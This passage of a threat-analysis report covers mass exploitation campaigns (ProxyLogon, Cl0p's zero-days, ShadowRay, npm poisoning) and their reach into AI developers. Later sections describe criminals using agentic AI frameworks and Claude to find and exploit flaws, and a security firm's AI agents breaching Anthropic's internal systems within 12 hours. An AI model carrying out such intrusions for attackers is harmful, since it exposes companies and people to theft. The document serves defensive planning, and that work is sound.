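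But even the owners who patched fastest were too late to avoid the mass scan, which began four days before a patch was available. Black Kingdom later broke into servers whose owners had been slowest to patch. Many of its break-ins took place between 18 and 20 March, when fewer than a fifth of servers remained vulnerable, yet it still installed web shells on about 1,500 systems.

### Web shells that survived the fix

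The patch replaced the faulty parts of Exchange but did not remove files the attackers had added, so anyone who knew a web shell's address and password could still send it commands. An owner who patched on 3 March and saw no sign of trouble might have had an intruder since the end of February.

A new attacker could also get into a server without the exploit, by finding a web shell that another group had left there and knowing or guessing its password. All ten of the web shells that CISA had analysed by mid-April were versions of China Chopper, a tool that many different groups use. ESET suspected that DLTMiner's operators, the first criminals known to have taken part in the Exchange attacks, got in this way. It had found the miner on servers that others had already attacked and could not link it to any particular web shell.

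Some attackers tried to keep newcomers out. On one server, the gang behind a mining network called Lemon Duck found a web shell and the password-stealing script from the DearCry attacks. It installed its own means of access, deleted the other attackers' files and then closed the first flaw with a legitimate clean-up script. Anyone scanning that server from outside would have counted it as safe. There is no reason to think criminals fixed many of the servers in Microsoft's figures, but the case shows that a server counted as fixed can still be compromised.

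Deleting the web shells didn't always keep attackers out either. Microsoft saw attackers create new administrator accounts and switch on remote access, which would let them return without a web shell. They could also return with stolen passwords, because companies rarely change the ones that backup programs and other automatic services use. By late March, many of the servers had shown no further activity. The attackers might have been saving their access for later or planning to sell it.

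At the end of March, hundreds of web shells were still on American servers, and the FBI asked a court for permission to remove them itself. The Washington Times (2021) dates the court order to 9 April. On 13 April the Justice Department (2021) announced that the FBI had copied and deleted the remaining shells of one early hacking group, later named Hafnium. The FBI sent a command through each shell that made the server delete the shell's file. Any attacker who knew about the shells could still have got into these servers the same way, six weeks after the fix came out.

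The servers' owners didn't know about the FBI's operation in advance, according to Breaking Defense's *DOJ Reveals Secret FBI Op To Clean Exchange Servers* (2021), and the FBI tried to notify them by email afterwards. Each web shell the FBI removed had a unique file name and location, which may be why the owners had missed it. The FBI didn't install the fix, look for other malicious software or remove any that the hackers had added through the shells. A server could therefore be rid of Hafnium's web shell but still have the original flaw and be running another group's software.

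### Why there was so little ransomware

Microsoft wrote on 25 March that the overall numbers of ransomware attacks had "remained extremely small". The attempts it had seen were either small in scale or full of errors. Tens of thousands of organisations had intruders on their mail servers, but only a tiny share of them had their files locked. This is strong evidence that when criminals take over a state's exploit, the damage they do is not proportional to the number of servers they can reach.

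This was partly because criminals had only a few days before most owners installed the fix, and skilled gangs may have been busy with other victims. As with MOVEit, locking a single server would also have done limited harm unless the attackers went further into the network. Black Kingdom's program tried to copy itself to other computers, but Microsoft thought this would rarely succeed except in very badly configured networks.

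Microsoft made its count only three weeks after the fix, however, and expected more skilled groups to use the stolen passwords later. If a gang logged in that summer with a password stolen from an Exchange server, investigators might never have connected the attack with ProxyLogon. More ransomware attacks therefore began with these flaws than Microsoft could see in March, though nothing indicates that the total came close to the number of break-ins.

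### From state use to criminal use

The interval between state and criminal use looks very different depending on whether it starts with the first attack or with the fix.

| Date in 2021 | Event | Days since first known attack | Days from the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January | First known attack, by Hafnium | 0 | 58 before |
| 26 February | Mass scanning begins | 54 | 4 before |
| 28 February | ESET sees the first of the other espionage groups | 56 | 2 before |
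| 5 March | ESET sees the first criminals, who install a cryptocurrency miner | 61 | 3 after |
| 10 March | Working exploit appears on GitHub | 66 | 8 after |
| 11 March | Microsoft warns of DearCry | 67 | 9 after |
| 18 March | Sophos detects Black Kingdom | 74 | 16 after |

Some of these dates are debatable. *ProxyChaos* (Tartare, 2022), an ESET researcher's review of the attacks, dates mass exploitation to 3 March, the day after the fix, rather than late February. Criminals may also have broken in earlier without anyone noticing. One group that ESET could not identify, which may have been criminal, attacked about 650 servers from 3 March onwards, starting within hours of the fix.

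Still, the criminals probably didn't need two months to learn the exploit. No known criminal used it while it was secret, and several did within days of the announcement. The 61 days mostly reflect how long Hafnium and Microsoft kept the flaws secret. If Microsoft had released the fix in January, the miners would probably have arrived that month. Skill seems to have affected how soon attackers arrived after the fix. Black Kingdom, the least skilled, came last and relied on published code.

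WannaCry also relied on a state's exploits but took longer to appear, about two months after Microsoft's fix. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and WannaCry's operators allegedly worked for a state themselves.

A company running Exchange in 2021 had about three days to install the fix if it wanted to keep criminals out. Even a company that met that deadline might not have been safe, because Hafnium's mass scan had left web shells on servers that other attackers could use. An AI developer that had planned only for criminals would therefore still have needed to search its servers for traces of a state's attack.

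## How often criminals use zero-days, and whether AI makes them cheaper

The criminals who attacked Exchange in 2021 relied on flaws that others had found, so quick patching kept most of them out. Quick patching doesn't keep out a gang that has its own zero-day, as Cl0p had for MOVEit. A developer that plans by attacker tiers can treat MOVEit as an exception if such campaigns are rare, but if criminals run one every year, the developer has to allow for zero-days even in its defences against untargeted attacks.

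### Cl0p's six campaigns

Cl0p has exploited zero-days on a large scale at least six times. The first four campaigns targeted file-transfer products. The fifth targeted Oracle E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their finances, purchasing and payroll. The sixth targeted Windchill and FlexPLM, two PTC programs that manufacturers and retailers use to manage their products and supply chains.

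The victim figures below come from different kinds of sources. Accellion counted its own affected customers, and Emsisoft compiled the MOVEit total from public records. The GoAnywhere and Cleo figures are Cl0p's claims. The Oracle figure comes from *The long tail of Clop’s PTC hack is just beginning to emerge* (Kapko, 2026), and the PTC figure comes from *Cl0p Ransomware Group Names Over 40 Victims of PTC Windchill Campaign* (Kovacs, 2026).

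| Product | First known attacks | Victims | Zero-day at first use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion File Transfer Appliance | December 2020 | Fewer than 100 | Yes |
| GoAnywhere | January 2023 | About 130 claimed | Yes |
| MOVEit Transfer | May 2023 | 2,773, mostly through suppliers | Yes |
| Cleo file-transfer products | December 2024 | More than 60 claimed in the first month | Yes, though Cleo had fixed a related flaw in October |
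| Oracle E-Business Suite | August 2025, possibly July | Dozens | Yes |
| PTC Windchill and FlexPLM | Early June 2026 | More than 40 named by Cl0p | Yes |

MOVEit has about twenty times as many victims as any other campaign in the table, but much of the difference comes from victims that lost data through their suppliers. At most about 430 of its known victims lost data from their own servers, roughly three times the GoAnywhere figure.

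Cl0p's campaigns have also become more frequent. Two years passed between the first and the second, but the five since January 2023 began about ten months apart on average. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a developer, or a supplier holding its files, runs any given product Cl0p picks, then over six campaigns there is a 47% chance that Cl0p picks at least one product that the developer or such a supplier runs.

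The Oracle campaign ran for weeks before the gang contacted its victims. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a review of the previous year's zero-days by Google's threat intelligence group, dates the first confirmed attacks to 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle had a patch. Suspicious activity goes back to 10 July. In late September, someone claiming to belong to Cl0p emailed executives at many organisations, saying their data had been stolen. According to SecurityWeek, Mandiant's investigators saw the campaign's downloader more often than any other malware in 2025.

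In the Windchill campaign, PTC disclosed the flaw on 17 June 2026 and released a patch the next day, but Cl0p had probably been breaking in since early June. Threatening emails followed in mid-July. According to Kapko, the security company ReliaQuest found that Cl0p had written a web shell specifically for Windchill, as it had for MOVEit. The Windchill shell came with tools for decrypting stored passwords, moving through a network and encrypting files. These tools would have made it much easier than in 2023 for Cl0p to move beyond the servers it first broke into, though they don't prove on their own that it did.

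A company's name on Cl0p's website is also weaker evidence than a confirmed theft. Philips and GE were still investigating the gang's claims in mid-August (Underhill, 2026, *Philips and GE Investigate Clop Ransomware Data Theft Claims*). Two other companies, Toast and Zebra, told Kapko that they had detected and contained intrusions with limited effects.

### How many zero-days criminals exploit

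Google's group recorded 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that the group could attribute only 42 of the 90. The table includes both Google's firm attributions and its likely ones. The state figure comes from Computer Weekly (2026), which lists 12 firm attributions and three more flaws that China probably exploited.

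| Who exploited the flaw first | Zero-days in 2025 | Share of all 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial spyware vendors and their customers | 18 | 20% |
| States | 15 | 17% |
| Criminals | 9 | 10% |
| Not attributed | 48 | 53% |

The nine criminal cases compare with five in 2024 and ten in 2023. These numbers vary too much to show a trend, but criminals exploited several zero-days in each of the three years.

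The criminals' share looks larger among the flaws that matter for mass exploitation. Spyware vendors concentrate on flaws in phones and browsers, which are little use to a gang that attacks companies' servers. Excluding the vendors' flaws, criminals account for 9 of the remaining 24 attributed flaws. That share is very uncertain, though, because in principle any number of the 48 unattributed flaws could be the work of criminals.

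A count of flaws also doesn't show how many victims each one affected. Cl0p used one or two flaws against dozens of Oracle customers, and Google counts each the same as a flaw that a spy used against a single phone. Only two of the nine criminal cases reportedly led to ransomware. In another, a Russian-led gang that overlaps with the group known as Evil Corp used a zero-day to get into victims' systems, the first time Google knows of the gang doing so.

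Cl0p is unusual in exploiting zero-days repeatedly. Google saw the hackers behind most Cl0p campaigns, or groups linked to them, exploit zero-days in four of the five years from 2021 to 2025. Most gangs have easier ways to break in. In the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the most common starting point, at 30%, was access that another attacker had already gained (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

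So zero-day campaigns are routine for one specialist gang and occasional for the rest. This fits RAND's assessment that individual zero-days are within the ordinary abilities of crime syndicates (OC3). It also makes the gap at SL2, which doesn't assume attackers will use zero-days, harder to justify.

### Why the counts miss quiet attackers

Extortionists have to reveal themselves to get paid, whereas spies benefit from staying hidden. Kutscher reports that intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases went undiscovered for a median of 14 days, compared with 122 days in espionage cases. Spies using one back door, BRICKSTORM, stayed for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, they may have no record of how it got in. The reported times exclude intruders who were never discovered.

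A flaw in VMware ESX, software that lets one physical machine run many virtual ones, shows how late state use of a zero-day can come to light. Broadcom fixed the flaw in July 2026. *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (Zorz, 2026) explains that Chinese spies had exploited it before then, most recently in early 2026, but that the security company CrowdStrike revealed this only in October. The flaw reduced the system's records of the intruders' actions. A count of exploited zero-days made that summer would have missed it.

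Google also has trouble detecting zero-days in edge devices. It counted 14 in 2025 but thinks the real number is higher, because most of these devices can't run the software that companies use to detect intruders.

Attribution adds another kind of error. The Evil Corp-linked gang exploited a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR that other hackers were exploiting in the same period. One group among them may overlap with a Russian group that both steals for money and spies, so analysts have to judge whether its attacks count as crime or espionage.

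Criminals' true share of zero-day use is probably smaller than 9 in 42, because states are harder to catch. But undiscovered spying by states doesn't reduce the nine known criminal cases, so a developer deciding whether to expect criminal zero-days should look at the number of cases rather than the share.

### How quickly attackers exploit new flaws

Mandiant, VulnCheck and Verizon publish figures on exploitation, but the figures measure different things. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, measures time from when a flaw gets an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Mandiant compares the date of first exploitation with the date the patch was released. Verizon counts breaches, regardless of how old the flaw is.

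| Measure | Earlier figure | Newest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant: average time from patch to exploitation | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck: median time from CVE entry to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| VulnCheck: share of exploited flaws already under attack by the day of the CVE entry | 29% (2025) | 23% (first half of 2026) |
| Verizon: share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw | 20% (2025 report) | 31% (2026 report) |

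The 2018 figure comes from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. VulnCheck's figures come from Garrity (2026), *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, and the two Verizon figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*.

Mandiant's figure of minus seven days means that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch. A few zero-days exploited long before their patches can produce this average, so it doesn't by itself show that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists, as Kutscher takes it to. If attackers first exploit eight flaws ten days after the patch and two flaws 75 days before it, the average is minus seven days, but the median is ten days after the patch. This is one reason Mandiant's average can be negative while VulnCheck's median is 80 days.

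VulnCheck's numbers show little sign of a surge in zero-days. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counted 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, so its 29% is about 128 flaws per half-year on average. In the first half of 2026, the figure was about 116, or 23% of 495 flaws. Both counts include flaws that were public before they got a CVE entry, so not all were zero-days. A third of the 495 were in content management systems, the programs that run websites, and many of those were in WordPress plugins that an AI developer may not use for anything important.

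Verizon's figures do show a large rise in break-ins that exploit a flaw. For the first time in the report's 19 years, these were the most common kind, ahead of those using stolen passwords. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blame mostly slow patching and, to a lesser extent, AI, and that the average time to patch grew by almost two weeks. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the incidents ran from November 2024 to October 2025, so the figures can't reflect the much stronger AI models released in 2026.

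### The NetScaler attacks of September 2026

In September 2026, attackers exploited two zero-days in NetScaler, a line of Citrix products that direct traffic to a company's servers and let staff log in remotely. One worked on any device with the default settings, using commands that the attacker had planted in the device's log. The other worked only if the owner had switched on an encryption option called DTLS.

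Suspected state hackers had been exploiting the DTLS flaw since at least early September and had broken into dozens of organisations in North America and Europe, including government bodies, banks and law firms, according to Zorz (2026), in *Suspected state-sponsored hackers exploited NetScaler zero-day since early September (CVE-2026-88772)*. In some intrusions, they disguised the commands to their web shells as requests for images. They also installed a tool to send traffic through the device into the victim's internal network.

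The logging flaw was also a zero-day at first, but within days attackers were exploiting it on a mass scale. Citrix confirmed both flaws on 27 September, when patches were available. The security company watchTowr then published an analysis of the logging flaw with a working exploit. Within minutes, decoy servers belonging to another company, Lupovis, began recording attacks from people scanning the whole internet for unpatched devices. By 29 September, *NetScaler zero-day exploitation escalates into mass attacks (CVE-2026-88771)* (Zorz, 2026) described the exploitation as widespread.

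A working ProxyLogon exploit appeared on GitHub eight days after the fix. NetScaler owners had at most two days to patch. Even those who patched in time had to check for earlier intruders, and Citrix warned that its detection script might miss some.

The case is weaker evidence about criminals than ProxyLogon is, because nobody has publicly identified the mass attackers. It also doesn't show a state's exploit passing to criminals, since the mass attacks exploited a different flaw with code that researchers had published. But companies that ran NetScaler faced much the same practical problem, with skilled intruders starting before the patch and many others coming just after it.

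### What AI-assisted attackers have done so far

Mandiant didn't consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. By autumn 2026, there was much more evidence of AI in real attacks. On 24 November, Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using "agentic" frameworks that developers had built for testing defences, in which an AI model plans and carries out the steps of an attack. They combined these frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

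The NCSC found that the frameworks worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run on a large scale. But they exploited only known kinds of weakness, and a typical criminal could already get everything they offered. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future versions may be stealthier. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

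In September, Google described a campaign in which a criminal group used several AI agents working together to steal thousands of login details in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, called this mass exploitation and expects criminals to prefer attacks that are "faster than we can respond to".

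Anthropic's September threat report suggests that AI has also helped people find flaws. The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group, including some university students, that ran an automated programme to find unknown flaws in network and security devices and write exploits for them. The group targeted about 50 organisations. In another case, a single French-speaking attacker used a previously undocumented WordPress flaw to create an administrator account without a password.

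Anthropic discovered these cases because the attackers used Claude, so its report wouldn't include people who use open models on their own computers. In these cases, small groups tried to find zero-days with AI, and one person exploited an undocumented flaw while using it. We can't tell from them how often such attempts succeed, or whether the French-speaking attacker could have found the WordPress flaw without help.

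### Finding a flaw, writing the exploit and using it widely

The NCSC expected AI's most important effect up to 2027 to be on finding flaws and writing exploits for them. It also thought AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws. The attacks it described in November fit the second prediction better, but evidence for the first has grown quickly.

Most of that evidence comes from tests and defensive work. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model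 was at finding flaws in practice.

In the newest test, which suggests further progress, two AI models solved the hardest hacking challenge built by Britain's AI Security Institute. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the testers hadn't planted a flaw in the simulated network, so the models had to find their own way in. The NCSC responded on 1 December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a title much more urgent than the agency's November findings. The two are compatible, because in November the agency described attacks that had already happened, and criminals who rely on cheap open models may not yet have the abilities seen in the test.

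Garrity is sceptical that AI-found flaws have made much difference to attacks. Attackers are known to have exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws published in the first half of 2026. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Glasswing. Garrity could trace 126 of them to published CVE entries, and attackers had exploited one of those.

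This is good evidence that publishing AI-found flaws hasn't yet led to a wave of attacks. But it is of little use for judging how many zero-days criminals find with AI, because criminals don't disclose the flaws they find or whether AI helped. Such a flaw would appear in VulnCheck's data only after someone detected its use in an attack, and probably without any mention of AI. The data also ends in June, before the rise that the NCSC reported.

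The evidence that AI makes it easier to exploit flaws widely is stronger than the evidence that it gives criminals more zero-days. Attackers have already used AI to run large campaigns in hours. Writing an exploit for a flaw that is already public falls between these two uses. Epoch found that AI clearly helps with this, which could let a gang begin mass exploitation without waiting for someone like watchTowr to publish working code.

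### How AI changes the cost per victim

Cheaper exploits and cheaper labour help different kinds of campaign. If *F* is the cost of the exploit, *N* the number of victims and *w* the cost of the work on each one, then:

*cost per victim = F/N + w*

The table compares a campaign on the scale of Windchill (40 victims) with one on the scale of MOVEit. It uses the $200,000 asking price for an Exchange exploit and assumes, for illustration, that sorting one victim's files and demanding a ransom costs $500 in skilled work.

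| | 40 victims | 2,700 victims |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $5,500 | $574 |
| AI makes the exploit 90% cheaper | $1,000 | $507 |
| AI makes the work on each victim 90% cheaper | $5,050 | $124 |

A cheaper exploit hardly matters in a campaign as large as MOVEit, because Cl0p already spreads the exploit's price over so many victims. Cheaper labour makes a big difference, because Cl0p may have had more victims in 2023 than it could handle, as Huntress suspected, and AI could do much of the work of reading and sorting stolen data.

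Cheaper exploits matter more for products with few users. With 40 victims, the cost per victim falls from well above $1,000, RAND's ceiling for amateurs, to exactly $1,000. Gangs could then profit from attacking specialised programs that were previously not worth the effort. Developers that feel safe because their software is obscure would be at greater risk.

The same saving on labour could also let attackers get further into each victim's network. Zorz's October article describes an AI-assisted campaign in which China-linked hackers took full control of 25 firewalls, then stole passwords from the servers that manage logins on the victims' networks. The labour needed for this kind of work limited SolarWinds' attackers to about 200 of their 18,000 possible victims. But the campaign Zorz describes was small, and its operators were probably not ordinary criminals.

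### What defenders gain from the same tools

A software vendor can use AI to find and fix a flaw before any gang finds it, which protects every customer who installs the fix. Vendors are already doing this on a large scale. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November that major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

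VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 are consistent with this. Compared with the previous six months, 45% more flaws were published and 10% more were newly exploited. But attackers sometimes take months or years to exploit a flaw, so exploitation may catch up.

Garrity concludes that, so far, AI models are more likely to help defenders find flaws first than to help attackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough. Both may be right, since Garrity is mainly talking about finding flaws before attackers do, and Chismon about responding once an attack is under way.

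When a vendor fixes a flaw that a gang might otherwise have found, a potential zero-day becomes a known flaw. Companies that patch within hours clearly benefit, but those that take weeks face a longer list of public flaws, and attackers can use AI to write the exploits. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", The Record reports.

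How much a customer gains therefore depends partly on who installs the patches. When PTC announced the Windchill flaw, it said it was already securing the copies it hosted for customers (*Customer & Partner Updates*, 2026). Customers that ran Windchill on their own servers had to secure their own copies, and Cl0p had probably already reached some of those customers.

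## Whether mass campaigns have hit AI developers

Untargeted campaigns have hit AI companies several times since 2023. In 2026, two of them reached OpenAI, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most advanced AI models). But no such campaign is publicly known to have taken a frontier developer's model weights. The closest known case is a series of criminal attacks on computing clusters whose owners have not been named. The attackers controlled machines that held model weights, but mainly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

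The attackers used different routes. Nuance, a speech-recognition company, and the owners of the clusters ran the exploited product themselves. Amazon lost staff data through a supplier. OpenAI installed software packages to which attackers had added malicious code. That route doesn't depend on a flaw in the victim's software.

The Oracle, NetScaler and Windchill campaigns may have hit more AI developers, since public accounts identify only some of the victims.

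### Nuance's MOVEit server

Nuance, which Microsoft owns, makes speech-recognition software that hospitals use. It ran MOVEit to exchange files with customers and business partners, according to the *Notice of Progress Software Security Incident* that Adventist Health posted for its patients. The settlement notice in a later lawsuit, *Salas v. Nuance Communications, Inc. Notice*, places the incident between 27 and 31 May 2023. The fix came out on 31 May, so faster patching probably wouldn't have protected Nuance.

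Fox reports in *Nuance adds 1.2M patients to the MOVEit hack victims list* that Nuance told 1,225,054 people Cl0p might have taken their personal data, including names, Social Security numbers and health information. Nuance filed a report with California's attorney general on 15 September, three and a half months after the theft. The theft may have affected more than a dozen of Nuance's customers, so Nuance was also one of the suppliers through which Cl0p reached other organisations.

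According to the notice Adventist Health posted, the attack affected only the MOVEit application and none of Nuance's own products. This fits what investigators found at Cl0p's other victims. Nuance lost patients' records, but no one has reported that it lost anything related to its AI. It agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle the resulting lawsuits, or about $7 for each person it had notified (*Nuance Communications Settles Lawsuit Over MOVEit Data Breach for $8.5 Million* (2025)).

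HEAL Security reports that NotPetya had also hit Nuance in 2017. Two campaigns hit the company within six years, and there is no sign that the attackers singled it out either time.

### Attacks on exposed Ray clusters

Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI work, such as training a model, across many machines. It accepts jobs through a web interface that, at the time of the attacks, didn't check who was sending them, so anyone who could reach the interface could run their own code on the cluster. According to Oligo Security's *ShadowRay Attack AI Workloads Actively Exploited in the Wild*, researchers reported this and four other flaws in late 2023. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, fixed the other four but disputed this one because it tells users in its documentation to run Ray only on protected networks.

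Whether this was a flaw or a feature, owners of exposed clusters had no patch to install, so their clusters stayed exposed until they blocked access from the internet. Many owners may not have known they needed to do this, since security scanners often ignore disputed flaws.

*ShadowRay*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attacks, dates the first campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, whose owners included medical companies, video-analytics companies and universities. The attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and copied scrambled passwords. The machines also held database passwords and access keys for services such as OpenAI, Slack and the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

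The second campaign was larger. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), another Oligo investigation, describes criminals who called themselves IronErn440 and may have been active since September 2024. By November 2025, more than 200,000 Ray servers, some of them decoys, were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign. The attackers used exploit code they had found online and scripts that an AI model had probably written. Once inside, they used Ray's own scheduling feature to run their program on every machine in a cluster. Rival gangs competing for the same clusters shut down each other's miners.

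On some machines, Lumelsky and Elbaz found files containing the weights of companies' own models. They write that the attackers "could steal them" but do not report that this happened. The attackers did take database passwords. One server was connected to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets.

Lumelsky and Elbaz say this archive would expand to petabytes. That is hard to believe, because it would require compressing the data more than 4,000-fold, and model weights barely compress. RAND put the weights of a leading model in 2024 at terabytes, so the archive almost certainly couldn't have held a model that size, although it could have held many smaller ones.

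These attackers exploited the program that ran the models, so they didn't have to break into an outlying server first and move towards the models from there. Under RAND's test, running code on a machine that held weights was enough for an attack to count as successful. The first break-in required little skill, so an OC1 or OC2 operation could have managed it.

The attackers' scripts counted a machine's processors, checked for the graphics chips that AI companies use, and searched for cloud passwords. This focus may explain why there is no evidence of stolen weights. A miner can earn money from a hijacked processor at once, but would have to find a buyer for an obscure company's model.

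Oligo, which sells protection against this kind of attack, doesn't name the victims. Anyscale says Ray's users include OpenAI and Amazon, but no public evidence connects either company to the compromised clusters. Renting the machines in the most valuable cluster that Lumelsky and Elbaz describe would cost $3 million to $4 million a year, very little for a frontier developer. The known victims were therefore probably smaller companies and research groups.

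### Amazon's staff data

*Amazon discloses employee data breach after May 2023 MOVEit attacks* (Paganini, 2024) reports that someone using the name Nam3L3ss posted more than 2.8 million records of employee data on a hacking forum in November 2024. Amazon, which builds AI models and runs a large cloud-computing business, AWS, confirmed that some of its employees' data was involved but didn't say how many people were affected.

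Amazon said the data came from a company that manages property for it and several other customers. *Amazon employee data leaked from MoveIt Transfer attack* (Culafi, 2024) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the leak included only work contact information, such as email addresses, desk phone numbers and building locations, and that Amazon and AWS systems "remain secure".

Hudson Rock, a security company, linked the data to MOVEit and dated it to May 2023. Amazon didn't mention MOVEit or name the supplier in its quoted statement. The date fits Cl0p's campaign, and Cl0p is the only group known to have exploited the MOVEit flaw that month, but it isn't clear how Nam3L3ss got the data.

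A list of names, phone numbers and offices could help someone impersonate a colleague, which is a common way to begin a targeted attack, though it contains nothing about how a model works. A developer reviewing its suppliers' security might also spend little time on a property manager. If Hudson Rock is right, criminals had the data for about 18 months before the public learned of it.

### Poisoned packages at OpenAI

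Programmers build most software partly from packages, code that other people have written and shared. They use tools that download packages from public registries such as npm, often automatically. An attacker who takes over a popular package can release a version with malicious code, and everyone who installs that version runs the code. Such an attack is untargeted, but it isn't mass exploitation, because it relies on the victims' trust in the package rather than a flaw in a product they run.

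The first of OpenAI's two cases involved a software package called Axios. On 31 March 2026, an automated process that OpenAI used to prepare its Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of the package, according to the company's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The process had access to a signing certificate, which Macs use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. Anyone who stole the certificate could have used it to make a fake ChatGPT app look genuine.

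OpenAI concluded that the malicious code had probably failed to copy the certificate, partly because of the order of the steps in the process. It replaced the certificate anyway, and said it had found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data, its systems or its intellectual property. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate* (2026), Google attributed the poisoning to a North Korean group it calls UNC1069, so the attack wasn't an ordinary criminal campaign.

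In the second case, about six weeks later, the attackers got further. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), dated 13 May, says malicious code from a poisoned package reached two employees' computers and then some of the internal source code repositories those employees could use. OpenAI says the attackers copied "only limited credential material" and no other code or information. It found no evidence that they later used those credentials, or that they reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property. The repositories held certificates for OpenAI's apps, so the company had to replace the certificates and ask Mac users to update for the second time that spring. OpenAI doesn't say who the attackers were.

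This is the closest any of these campaigns is known to have come to a frontier developer's algorithmic insights. The malicious code searched for passwords and keys, which it could use to spread. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm Compromise Tells Us About Software Trust* explains that the code used stolen npm keys to publish poisoned versions of other packages. If the attackers had wanted source code, they might have taken some from the same repositories, though larger transfers would have been easier to notice.

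OpenAI had begun rolling out new protections after the Axios incident, but the two computers hadn't yet received the settings that would have blocked the package. One of these settings delays installing a new version until it has been public for a set time, giving others a chance to find malicious code first.

That is the opposite of the usual advice to patch quickly. A developer can follow both rules by hurrying security fixes for internet-facing servers and delaying routine updates to programmers' packages, but it then has to tell the two apart. It also can't rely on checking where a package came from, because the attackers had misused TanStack's own publishing system and the poisoned versions carried genuine signatures.

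Other poisonings in 2026 show how far this route can reach:

- In June, attackers poisoned more than 140 packages belonging to Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents. Microsoft blamed a North Korean group that was looking for cryptocurrency wallets (Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea*).
- In August, a self-spreading program called ChainDrop poisoned more than 430 packages with a combined two billion installations a month, according to Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*. That figure measures the packages' normal popularity and not how many people installed the poisoned versions.

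### The Cathedral researchers at Anthropic

The intrusion at a frontier developer that exposed the most varied internal information was a targeted security test rather than a criminal campaign. In October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral was working under a programme that lets outside researchers test the company's security. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through business software made by other companies and reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

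Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records (Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). The company said the researchers never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum.

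Anthropic said the researchers had spent days failing to break into its own software before they turned to the outside products, so the 12 hours cover only the route that worked. This supports the argument for planning by exposure, because Anthropic also depended on products that many others use, and a criminal who found the same flaws could have tried them on every customer of those products. Nobody has named the products, however, so outsiders can't tell how many companies use them or how easily someone could have found the flaws with a scan.

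Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings for the Washington Post. He said connected outside software was a problem for everyone but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). That response was quick by most standards, but it might have been too slow against Cl0p, which took files within minutes of getting in during some of the MOVEit attacks.

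### The cases by route

| Company | Date | Route | Taken or exposed | Not reached, according to the company | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
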